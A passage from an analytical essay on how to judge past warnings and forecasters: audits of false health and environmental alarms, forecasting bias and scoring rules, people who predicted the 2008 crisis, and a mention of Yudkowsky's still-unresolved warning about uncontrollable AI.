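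Warnings that appeared amid news of other health threats were also more often false. Mazur had expected this because he suspected that "derivative" warnings, which grow out of an issue that is already popular, would be less reliable.

He had also expected heavy publicity to be a bad sign, but warnings that journalists or their sources had worked to publicise were as likely to be valid as those that got routine coverage. A critic who dismisses a warning as media hype is therefore relying on a feature that did not distinguish true alarms from false ones in this collection.

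Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on the pesticide DDT, was the most influential warning of the period, but it had neither of Mazur's two signs of a true warning. Carson had scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, not as a researcher at an institution. Her readers also remembered two recent alarms, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. An official who relied on Mazur's signs would have given her book a low priority.

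The link between scientific sources and true warnings may be partly a product of Mazur's method. He counted a source as reputable if qualified scientists had done the work at a recognised institution, and he mostly judged truth by what recognised institutions later concluded. If those institutions all missed a hazard, an outsider's warning about it would look both unscientific and false. This could make the difference between scientists and advocates look larger than it was, though it cannot explain the whole difference, since thalidomide was dangerous by anyone's standard. Anyone who codes such cases today also knows how the famous ones ended, and may judge the original source more favourably if the warning proved right.

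### Neglected hazards and a search for false alarms

Lawless's cases included alarms that came true and alarms that did not. The 14 case studies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) all covered hazards that governments had neglected, including asbestos, the industrial chemical benzene, pollution of the Great Lakes and the collapse of fisheries. The agency concluded that governments had ignored early warnings and even some "loud and late" ones.

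The European Environment Agency asked its authors to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not with modern hindsight, as the environmental news site edie reported in *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The request was sensible, but a similar instruction did little to reduce hindsight bias among the jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment. The agency's request also could not affect the choice of cases. The introduction to its second volume (2013) describes them only as "a selection" of hazards.

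The editors of the 2001 volume had also looked for cases in which governments took precautions that proved unnecessary. They invited industry representatives to submit examples but found none suitable. edie named two possibilities for future study, the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea and Y2K. The second volume included a chapter meant to fill this gap, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. It examined 88 cases that somebody had called overreactions and accepted only four of them as overreactions.

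They were testing a common objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive. Critics say that this leads governments to regulate many harmless things. Hansen and Tickner called such a mistake a regulatory false positive and set two conditions for it:

- The authorities suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Ordering more research did not count.
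- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They took this grade from a scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which it means a confidence of 67 to 95 per cent.

Hansen and Tickner looked for alleged false alarms by searching the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and by interviewing people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a few works, including Mazur's book and a 2001 book by Steven Milloy, who later compiled the 2019 list of failed predictions with Ebell. For each case, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then reviews by national agencies, then papers in scientific journals. When the reviews disagreed, Hansen and Tickner usually rejected the claim that the alarm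 had been false.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **The risk was real** | 28 | Acid rain |
| **The jury is still out** | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| **No authority regulated it** | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| **The critics defined the risk too narrowly** | 7 | Nuclear power |
| **The issue was a trade-off between two risks** | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| **Regulatory false positive** | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

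Two books from the 1990s dismissed acid rain as little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or people. In 1996 a US government research programme concluded that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid deposition had harmed some highly sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir at high altitude in the eastern states. This finding was enough for Hansen and Tickner to count the case as real. The books were wrong to dismiss the threat, but a warning that forests were dying across the continent would also have been wrong.

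Most reviews had concluded that mobile phones were probably safe for people who had used them for less than ten years, but few studies had followed users for longer. Hansen and Tickner argued that critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. However, few false alarms about cancer could meet their standard. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which they cite as a model of strictness, had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category.

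Nitrites are preservatives that keep meat free of the bacteria that cause botulism. In the 1970s American scientists found that nitrites can react with other substances in food to form carcinogens. The government did not ban them, because a ban might have prevented some cancers but caused some botulism. In 1978 it required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Critics later called the affair an unfounded scare, but Hansen and Tickner thought the government had responded sensibly to a real problem.

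Hansen and Tickner rejected the nuclear case because the critics had considered only the danger to people living near power stations. The critics complained that fear after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had stopped the United States from building new reactors. Hansen and Tickner replied that waste and high costs were also reasons not to build, and that utilities had been cancelling or delaying reactors since before the accident.

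The MMR case matters most for estimating how often warnings are right. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies then found no such link, and in 2004 ten of the study's authors withdrew their support for its findings. Many British parents had refused the vaccine in the meantime. By any ordinary definition this was a harmful false alarm. Hansen and Tickner excluded it because health agencies had recommended the vaccine throughout and never restricted it.

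### The four accepted cases

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. Experts advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when the government suspended the programme in December. By then it had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among the vaccinated. The government later paid $83 million in compensation.

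The epidemic never came, and vaccination cannot explain why, because four-fifths of Americans went without the vaccine and the virus did not reappear anywhere else in the world that winter. The warning was therefore a much clearer false alarm than the one about Y2K.

Hansen and Tickner nevertheless doubt that the decision was wrong, given what was at stake. Every known new strain had led to a major epidemic, and in 1957 the vaccine had come too late for most people. But there were reasons to question the decision at the time. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. In England, researchers infected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed even minor symptoms.

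The artificial sweetener saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and the United States required a warning label in 1977. Most scientists now believe that saccharin does not affect people the same way. Food irradiation kills insects and bacteria with radiation. US regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 after studies found harm in animals, and they approved no further uses for years. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner counted irradiation as a false alarm only for consumers, because they had no similar evidence on workers' safety.

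The other case Hansen and Tickner accepted was southern corn leaf blight, which had destroyed part of the American maize harvest in 1970. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture expected the disease to return and planned for extra planting. The disease did return, but the warning was wrong about its severity. It did far less damage, probably because of the weather. For acid rain, Hansen and Tickner treated limited damage as enough to make the risk real. By that standard, they could have rejected this case as well.

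### Why 13 of 31 and 4 of 88 do not conflict

Mazur scored alarms from Lawless's collection, which held both true and false ones, and found that 42 per cent were false. Hansen and Tickner collected accusations that an alarm was false and upheld 4 of 88, or fewer than 5 per cent, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Warnings that everyone accepted as true had little chance of entering Hansen and Tickner's list, since nobody would have called them false.

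In an invented example, newspapers carry 1,000 health warnings over a generation, 400 of them false, and regulators act on 30 of the false ones. Critics publish books that name 88 cases of overreaction, but only four of these are among the 30. The other 84 are real hazards, open questions or alarms that regulators ignored. An auditor using Hansen and Tickner's definition would accept only 4 of the 88 as false positives, although 40 per cent of the original warnings were false.

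The number of false alarms among the 88 also changes a lot with the definition. Including the 11 alarms that no authority regulated would raise it from 4 to as many as 15, depending on how many of them were groundless, as the MMR alarm was. If disputed cases also counted as false until somebody demonstrated harm, the total could reach 47, more than half. A stricter reader might count only the 28 real risks and the 4 accepted false positives, which would make one in eight false. None of these figures is a share of all warnings, because the list began with complaints.

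The two percentages are compatible, but some of the verdicts behind them conflict. Seven of the 88 entries cite Mazur for the claim that the alarm was false, and Hansen and Tickner rejected that claim in all seven. They classed mercury in fish and the flavour enhancer MSG as real risks, and the cranberry scare as an open question. They found that nobody had regulated enzyme detergents or the chemical spray Mace. They called NTA, another detergent ingredient, a trade-off, and thought the verdict on pollution from taconite mining took too narrow a view of the risk. None of the four cases they accepted as false alarms was among Mazur's 31, so no case is judged a false alarm in both collections.

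Their verdicts could raise the share of Mazur's warnings that were borne out from 58 per cent to 77 per cent, without any new cases or experiments. If the seven were all among his 13 false alarms, two would move to the valid side and five would drop out, leaving 20 valid warnings and six false ones.

### Are false alarms rare?

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", which are hazards that governments neglected. In an earlier paper on the same 88 cases, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner go further and conclude that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle in future.

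Comparing false positives with neglected hazards requires counting both in the same way, but only the false positives have been counted. A case counted as a false positive only if it appeared in a published complaint or an interview and then survived an audit. The 2001 volume's editors picked their neglected hazards one by one from history. Nobody collected 88 alleged cases of neglect, rejected the unresolved ones, and reported how many were left. Such an audit might well find more than four, since asbestos alone killed a very large number of people. But *Late lessons* doesn't measure how much more common neglect is than overreaction.

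Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that Hansen and his colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he said that they treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. They also counted the dioxin danger as real partly on the assumption that children would eat contaminated soil. Under criteria like these, even a nonexistent risk can count as real, which might explain why they found so few false positives.

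Cox's objection is strongest when the two standards are compared. Classifying a warning as a false positive required high confidence that there was no harm, while classifying it as a real risk required only a hazard and some exposure to it. A ban based on weak evidence could therefore be classified as "real" or "still out", but would rarely be classified as a mistake. Even so, the objection does not justify all of the critics' examples of supposed overreactions, which include ozone depletion, global warming, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Anyone who accepted the critics' lists without checking them would have greatly overestimated the number of false alarms.

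Hansen and Tickner admit that sorting the cases is partly subjective and that other researchers might count differently. They say that they made their categories as transparent as possible so that others could repeat the work, and that with so many cases they are confident that genuine false positives are a small part of the list. This is a fair defence of the claim that most of the 88 accusations fail, which would probably hold even if many cases were reclassified. It does not address false alarms that never appeared in the critics' books.

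Industry's failure to supply good examples for the 2001 volume is better evidence on that point. Companies have good reason to remember needless regulations that cost them money, so if such cases were common, their representatives could probably have produced a few. The strength of this evidence depends on what the editors counted as a suitable case and how hard people in industry tried to find examples for a book about neglected warnings.

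Hansen and Tickner also suggest why the critics' lists contain so many mistakes. Some companies have recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on evidence against their products, whether or not the risk was real. Another explanation, they argue, is that regulators have concentrated on avoiding false positives, and that court review and cost-benefit tests slow down any action on uncertain evidence. If so, officials seldom act early, and we would expect few unnecessary regulations. This makes the case for precaution harder to prove, because we can't infer much from that small number about how many there would be if governments applied the precautionary principle widely, which was the critics' worry.

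Finally, they argue that unnecessary precautions usually do less harm than neglect. Governments can reverse a mistaken rule fairly quickly, and the four cases had some useful results, such as the national disease-tracking system that the swine flu programme led to. This argument for tolerating more false alarms could be right even if they are common. An official who accepts it still needs to know roughly how common they are, because the harm from unnecessary precautions grows with their number.

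### Twenty early efforts against distant threats

Most of the hazards in these collections were already present when someone raised the alarm, so people who worry about a danger decades away need different precedents. In its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, investigated whether anyone had ever prepared successfully for a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems, or feedback on whether the preparations were working. The group thought work on AI risk had many of these features.

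Twenty leads came from searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about half an hour on each and rated it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The overall score was a weighted average, with 45 per cent of the weight on the number of years in advance and 23 per cent on the lack of feedback. The rest was split among the complexity of the prediction, the novelty of the threat, its severity, the lack of scientific concern, and how specific the solution was to the threat.

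For comparison, Korzekwa also scored two cases that had already been studied at greater length. Leó Szilárd, a physicist who foresaw the nuclear chain reaction and tried to keep the research from Nazi Germany, scored 7.24. The 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering, scored 5.70. None of the new cases scored higher than Szilárd, and AI Impacts found no clear example of a prescient action among them, though it considered six worth a closer look.

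| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| **Antibiotic resistance** | 7.11 |
| **Encryption that can withstand quantum computers** | 6.80 |
| ***The Population Bomb*** | 5.99 |
| **Y2K** | 5.76 |
| **Preparations for a religious apocalypse** | 4.88 |
| **Hurricane Katrina** | 4.18 |
| **Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol** | 3.74 |

The survey's scores measure how closely a case resembles early work on AI risk, regardless of whether the warning was true. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famines that did not happen, yet it ranks well above Katrina. People who prepared for a religious apocalypse rank above Patterson, a chemist who was right about lead. Patterson scores low because the pollution had already happened when he began to fight it. The survey therefore can't show how often such warnings come true.

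Some of the threats could not yet be scored as true or false. When AI Impacts scored the quantum computing case, no quantum computer had broken the encryption in common use, and the great solar storm that engineers are preparing for had not struck. The survey was designed to find efforts that begin decades before a threat, and these are especially likely to be unresolved when someone collects them.

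The ratings are also very uncertain, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Korzekwa gave each case a low estimate, a high estimate and a best guess, and the high estimate was on average 80 per cent above the low one. At their high estimates, more than half of the cases would have outscored Szilárd. The highest-ranked case shows the kind of error a half-hour assessment can produce. In his Nobel lecture of 1945, Alexander Fleming warned that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant microbes. AI Impacts dates this warning to more than 20 years before the first documented resistance to the drug, but doctors had reported penicillin-resistant staphylococci in hospital patients by 1942. Because the score depends heavily on how many years in advance a warning came, correcting such an error could move a case far down the list.

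Korzekwa had expected several of the efforts to have had almost no feedback, but all of them had enough to learn from. People preparing New Orleans for a great hurricane could study smaller ones, and the Swiss, who built mountain fortresses against invasion, could watch other countries' wars. AI Impacts offers two interpretations. Feedback may be so common that people working on AI risk will get it too, or AI may be a rare exception. The survey is not enough to tell which is right, because its cases came from what people happened to remember, and efforts without feedback may have failed early and left little to remember.

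## The forecasting records of people who were right once

People who can't assess a warning themselves often judge it by who gave it, and take it more seriously if that person has been right before. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) recount in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that after the 2008 financial crisis, economists who had predicted it received a great deal of attention and a reputation for superior foresight. They cite a 2011 New York Times headline, "A seer on banks raises a furor on bonds", about Meredith Whitney, whom Clarke and Eddy later chose as their Cassandra of the recession. In December 2010 she had predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and other local borrowers, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Defaults over the next year came to a small fraction of that.

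One failed forecast does not make Whitney a poor analyst. But in general, people who correctly predicted one extreme event can be expected to often be wrong about the next.

### Why overreaction produces correct predictions

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the business-school researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang present a model in which a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. Forecasters who overreact to weak signals predict extreme events often, so they make most of the correct predictions of these events as well as most of the mistaken ones.

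An invented example shows roughly how large the effect is. Two forecasters predict next year's inflation in 10,000 countries. For each country, both receive the same tip, which is the true figure plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as the true figures do. On average, half of the difference between a tip and the average rate is therefore error. The careful forecaster corrects for this by predicting a figure halfway between the two, while the other predicts the tip itself. Inflation counts as extreme if it is more than two standard deviations above average, which happens in about 228 of the countries.

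| | Extreme outcomes predicted | Predictions that came true | Share that came true | Average squared error (careful forecaster = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful forecaster** | 23 | 14 | 61% | 1 |
| **Overreacting forecaster** | 786 | 145 | 18% | 2 |

Suppose a listener thinks the two types are equally common, and hears only that someone correctly predicted extreme inflation in one of these countries. The odds are about ten to one that the forecaster overreacts.

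The careful forecaster's extreme predictions come true more than three times as often as the overreacting forecaster's, so a correct one is a reason to trust whoever made it. But the overreacting forecaster makes about 34 times as many extreme predictions, which matters more. Someone whose bold warning was right therefore deserves more trust than someone whose equally bold warning was wrong, but it is much less clear that they deserve more trust than a colleague who gave no warning.

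The example assumes that everyone has the same information, but real experts often don't. A forecaster with perfect information would predict all 228 extreme outcomes with no false alarms, while the overreacting forecaster correctly predicts 145 and raises 641 false alarms. A correct extreme prediction is therefore somewhat more likely to come from the well-informed forecaster, and the listener's conclusion depends mainly on which type is more common. Counting false alarms is the surest way to tell the types apart. Ivor van Heerden had storm-surge models of New Orleans that most people did not, which is a reason to put him with the well informed.

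### Experiments and economists' forecasts

Denrell and Fang report that two laboratory experiments gave results consistent with the model. Denrell summarised the results in a 2013 interview with Harvard Business Review, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. People who made wild but successful bets were remembered for those successes, but on average they were the worst predictors.

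The researchers also looked at forecasts that about 50 economists made for a Wall Street Journal survey between July 2002 and July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20 per cent above or below the economists' average prediction. Economists who correctly predicted more extreme outcomes tended to have larger errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53. The economist who correctly predicted the most, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the other economists.

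Sung Won Sohn made the most accurate forecast in the last period of the data, when he was one of the few to predict high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian clothing firm that could not make its $250 jeans fast enough to meet demand. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Strong demand at one clothing firm is a weak signal of inflation, but we can't tell from one case whether Sohn usually gave weak signals too much weight.

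Three years is a short time for a study of rare events. A single unexpected rise in energy prices could have produced several of the surprises, and an economist who always expected high inflation would have predicted all of those. Later work suggests exaggerated forecasts were not limited to those years. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, examined expectations about the economy in 89 countries since 1989 and found them "too extreme" at every horizon from the current year to ten years ahead. But they used average expectations, so their results do not show whether the individuals who predicted the surprises were the worst forecasters.

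The correlation is also partly arithmetic. Someone who often predicts extreme outcomes will get more of them right and will also be far off in ordinary years, even with some real insight. Denrell and Fang's model works this way, so the point does not refute them. But it does mean that their figures don't support Denrell's stronger statement that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". One could test that statement by comparing economists who made the same number of bold predictions to see whether those with more successes did better afterwards.

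The extreme forecasts may have been deliberate rather than overreactions. Denrell chose the survey because he thought its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce (2004), who studied the same newspaper's panel in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, cite work suggesting that professionals may gain from being more extreme than accuracy alone would justify. An unknown economist loses little by being wrong along with everyone else, but could become famous by being the only one who was right. Whether the last forecast was exaggerated by mistake or on purpose makes little difference to someone deciding whether to believe the next one.

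For anyone concerned with disasters, the most serious objection to judging forecasters by average error is that it doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. Predicting a crash that doesn't come may cost investors some profit, while missing a real one may ruin them. A forecaster with a poor average could still be the one to listen to if the errors were mostly harmless and the successes prevented great losses.

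### Scoring the quiet years

The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts that state a probability, helps answer that objection. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The table applies it to ten years with one crash.

| Yearly forecast of a crash | Score in each quiet year | Score in the crash year | Average over ten years |
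|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| **10%** | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| **0%** | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

A forecaster who is certain of a crash every year scores ten times worse over a decade with one crash than a forecaster who always put the chance at 10 per cent. But the first has a perfect score for the year of the crash and the second looks foolish, and that is the year when journalists look for someone who saw it coming.

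Lerch and colleagues showed the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another had the same information but added two and a half standard deviations to every forecast. The average error was 0.64 for the first and 2.51 for the second. When the researchers scored only the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the second forecaster did better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35 for the first.

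If the public checks forecasts only after disasters, forecasters can gain by exaggerating. As *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains, nobody evaluates an exaggerated forecast if no disaster follows, but its maker gets great credit if one does. Forecasters who don't exaggerate may be punished, which gives them another reason to warn too often. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. They were cleared on appeal, and Italy's supreme court upheld the acquittals in 2015.

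Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened. For example, one could take all the years in which an economist called a crash likely and calculate the share in which a crash occurred. Researchers most interested in extremes can also use scoring rules that give extra weight to that part of each forecast. These rules score forecasts for quiet years too, so exaggeration does not improve a forecaster's score.

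The Brier score is less good at detecting complacency. The forecaster who said every year that a crash was impossible scores 0.10, almost as well as the one who said 10 per cent. The logarithmic score, another common measure, would separate them completely, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who rules out something that then happens. With only one crash in the record, the ranking of forecasters can depend on the choice of measure.

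None of these scores includes the cost of a mistake, but the person using the forecast can add it afterwards. High stakes are therefore a good reason to act on a low probability, but not to prefer forecasters who overstate it. Suppose protection against a crash costs $1 million a year and an unprotected crash costs $20 million. With a 10 per cent chance of a crash, the expected loss is $2 million a year, so protection is worth buying every year, whether the user relies on the 10 per cent forecaster or the one who is certain of a crash. If protection cost $5 million a year, someone relying on the 10 per cent forecast would correctly go without it, while someone relying on the other would waste $30 million over the decade.

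Long records can also reveal skill. *How accurate are market forecasters?* scores 68 stock market forecasters, giving more weight to specific and longer-range forecasts. Most did no better than chance, but 11 scored above 60 per cent, and the best was right 78.7 per cent of the time. Two scored only about 17 per cent. Some people in a group that large will score very high or very low by luck, so an investor would want to see whether the leaders did well again on new forecasts.

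### Twelve people who foresaw the financial crisis

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming. Glenn Stevens, the governor of Australia's central bank, said a few weeks later that he did not know anyone who had predicted it. Bezemer (2009) replied in *No One Saw This Coming* with a list of 12 people who had, including the economists Nouriel Roubini, Robert Shiller and Wynne Godley.

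Bezemer, an economist at Groningen University, knew that some commentators are like a stopped clock, which is right twice a day. He therefore set four conditions for inclusion:

- The person had to explain how they reached their conclusion.
- They had to predict a recession as well as a fall in property prices, and explain the connection.
- They had to have made the prediction themselves, in public.
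- The prediction had to have some timing attached.

Bezemer applied these criteria strictly enough to exclude some famous people. Raghuram Rajan, an economist who warned in 2005 that badly designed incentives were making finance dangerous, is missing because he did not say when trouble would come. The list is much better documented than most collections of vindicated warnings, and it is enough to show that Stevens was wrong. But Bezemer did not count how often the same people had predicted crashes that never came.

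The timing condition was also loose. Kurt Richebächer, who wrote an investment newsletter, predicted in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future" and cause a deep recession. The recession began in December 2007. According to Bezemer's summary, Godley had argued since 2000 that a housing slowdown would cause a recession "in the medium term". In 2005, Fred Harrison used an 18-year cycle to forecast that the British property market would turn at the end of 2007 or early in 2008, and it did. His forecast deserves much more credit for timing than Richebächer's.

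Some of the forecasts were wrong in their details. Dean Baker expected the American economy to shrink by 0.7 per cent in 2007, but it grew by 2 per cent. Bezemer calls this "only slightly premature". Jakob Brøchner Madsen predicted that Danish house prices would fall by up to 40 per cent, and by the end of 2008 they had fallen by 12 per cent. These errors are reasonable for people who correctly predicted the direction when the general view was against them, but a critic compiling a list of failed predictions could have used either one.

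Steve Keen's entry has a bigger problem because his predictions for his own country, Australia, did not come true. He was right about the global danger of excessive debt, but in December 2006 he also wrote that Australia would soon be in recession and might already be in one. Bezemer, writing in June 2009, supported this with forecasts from the International Monetary Fund and Australia's central bank that the economy would shrink that year. It grew instead, and Australia avoided a recession. Keen also forecast a fall of up to 40 per cent in Australian house prices, but they rose to new highs, and in 2010 he settled a lost bet by walking more than 200 kilometres from Canberra to Mount Kosciuszko.

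Bezemer answers the stopped-clock problem by saying that lucky guessers will not share a theory. The people on his list did share one, he argues, because they all paid attention to debt and to the difference between financial wealth and real assets, which standard economic models left out. This is a sensible way to separate insight from random guessing, but it does not rule out a shared theory that predicts too many crashes, since everyone who held it would be right together when a crash came. To rule that out, Bezemer would have had to find economists who used the same kind of model before 2000 and count how often they predicted recessions that did not happen. He also chose the 12 first and looked for what they had in common afterwards, as Clarke and Eddy did with their coefficient.

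### Overconfidence among security officials

The people who receive warnings have forecasting records too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four institutions, including the US National War College, that made the surveys part of their courses. Each person was given 30 to 40 statements and estimated the probability that each was true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some concerned the future.

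Statements to which the officials gave a 90 per cent chance were true only 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent to everything, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.250. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence outweighed it. Officials who were more certain also tended to be less accurate, which is a reason not to take a confident tone as a sign that a warning is sound.

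The officials also leaned towards false positives, tending to believe statements that were false. To check whether the wording caused this, Friedman asked some of them to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 such pairs, the average total was 110 per cent, and 244 pairs exceeded 100.

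The officials overrated whatever statement was put to them, whether alarming or reassuring. They will probably give a somewhat high estimate if asked how likely an attack is, and also if asked how likely peace is. But people assessing a warning are nearly always asked about the danger. Friedman suggests that this bias may contribute to threat inflation, and recommends that analysts estimate the chances of several possible explanations together. In 2002, for instance, American analysts concentrated on whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, when it was using them for ordinary rockets.

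Friedman acknowledges that the officials answered quickly and had less at stake than they would at work. Real intelligence reports go through more checks, and a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts found that the forecasts were too cautious. The officials' overconfidence could be at least partly corrected. A randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' mistakes and had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That was still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time.

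### The warnings that were open in 2017

For the second half of *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy picked seven people whose predictions nobody could yet check. Clarke told Big Think that they were examining these people "to find out if they are" Cassandras, and that they had chosen the issues first and then looked for someone warning about each. They could not have selected people for being right, so these seven are a fairer test than the seven past disasters. But they stated no rule for choosing the issues, and seven is a very small sample. By December 2026 the seven people's warnings stood as follows.

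| Warning | Person | What has happened since | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pandemic disease** | Laurie Garrett, journalist | COVID-19 killed millions of people | Borne out |
| **Misuse of gene editing** | Jennifer Doudna, biochemist | A scientist in China edited human embryos, and children were born from them | Borne out in part |
| **Attacks on computer-controlled machinery** | Joe Weiss, engineer | Several serious attacks, but no catastrophe | Borne out in part |
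| **Rapid sea-level rise** | James Hansen, climate scientist | Seas have risen by a few millimetres a year | Unresolved |
| **Asteroid impact** | David Morrison, astronomer | No destructive impact on a city | Unresolved |
| **Nuclear winter** | Alan Robock, climate scientist | No nuclear war | Unresolved |
| **Artificial intelligence beyond human control** | Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | Much more capable AI, but no such catastrophe | Unresolved |

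None of the seven warnings has failed, but a warning with no deadline can come true at any time without being late. Anyone who scores such warnings after nine years will therefore find some successes and hardly any failures, regardless of how good the warnings were.

Garrett's forecast is the clear success. In 2023 a Goodreads reviewer of her book asked "Well, who is right now?" and answered with her name. But others had given similar warnings. Common Dreams' *Our Planet, Our Future* (2021) quotes a 2017 CNN report in which public health experts said the risk of a global pandemic was greater than ever. Influenza pandemics had begun in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so the chance of a new pandemic in any given decade was roughly one in three. Even a prediction that was certain to come true would therefore be only about three times as likely to succeed as an uninformed one. If we count only pandemics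 at least as deadly as COVID-19 and exclude the slower spread of AIDS, the only earlier case in that century is 1918, and the ratio rises to about ten.

Garrett also warned that governments were badly prepared. Bayesian Investor remarked in 2018 that experts would probably complain about this however well prepared governments were. Many governments did turn out to be unprepared for the pandemic, so the complaint was correct. But if experts always make it, an official who heard it in 2017 could not have learned much from it.

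Doudna helped invent CRISPR, a tool for changing genes, so she understood the technology better than almost anyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. This was the kind of reckless use Doudna had feared. Clarke described the danger differently in Big Think's *3 Dire Warnings That Could Stop Global Catastrophe*, warning that gene editing could create superhumans and a worldwide caste system. Nothing like that has happened, so whether the warning has come true depends on whether one scores Doudna's version or Clarke's.

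Weiss's warning has the same problem. In 2017 attackers broke into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant and caused a shutdown. The attack bears out his claim that such systems are vulnerable, but it did not kill anyone. Attackers had already cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, before the book came out, so further attacks were easy to predict.

Morrison and Robock warned about dangers that may not appear for a very long time. If an asteroid large enough to destroy a city strikes the Earth about once in a thousand years, there was a 99 per cent chance that none would strike between 2017 and 2026, so the absence of an impact is almost no evidence against Morrison's warning. Robock's warning is about what would happen after a nuclear war, so years of peace can't test it. Retellings also leave the content of his warning uncertain. Eddy told InsideHook in *'Warnings'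 Delivered by New Book* (2017) that India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear winter with five weapons each, whereas Robock's best-known study of such a war assumed 100 bombs in total.

Hansen's case is the best test of whether to trust somebody's second warning, because Clarke and Eddy regard his 1988 testimony on climate change as vindicated. In a 2016 paper, he warned that the sea could rise by several metres within 50 to 150 years, much faster than most of his colleagues expect. Denrell and Fang's argument gives some reason for caution about anyone so far from the consensus, and Hansen also forecast droughts for the 1990s that did not come. But he based his successful forecast of global temperature on a physical model rather than a hunch, so it is fair evidence that he understands the climate. It is weaker evidence that he is right about how fast ice sheets break up, a different problem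 that scientists understand less well.

Yudkowsky warned of AI that becomes more intelligent than people and that nobody can control. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every expert expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within 70 years, and that most expected it by 2040. Bayesian Investor objected that fewer than half of experts predicted this, and suspected that Clarke and Eddy had confused it with AI reaching human level. Neither date has passed. Clarke also spoke of AI that would write better software than human programmers, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Such progress makes one step in the warning more plausible, but it does not yet help much in deciding between Yudkowsky and people who expected powerful AI to be safe, because they predicted it too.

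## How each side uses past warnings in the AI risk debate

Both sides of the AI risk debate cite history, although no one yet knows how warnings like Yudkowsky's will turn out. People who discount the danger point to old panics over novels, radio and coffee, while people who fear it point to experts who were wrongly certain that something was impossible or safe.

### Andreessen's moral panics

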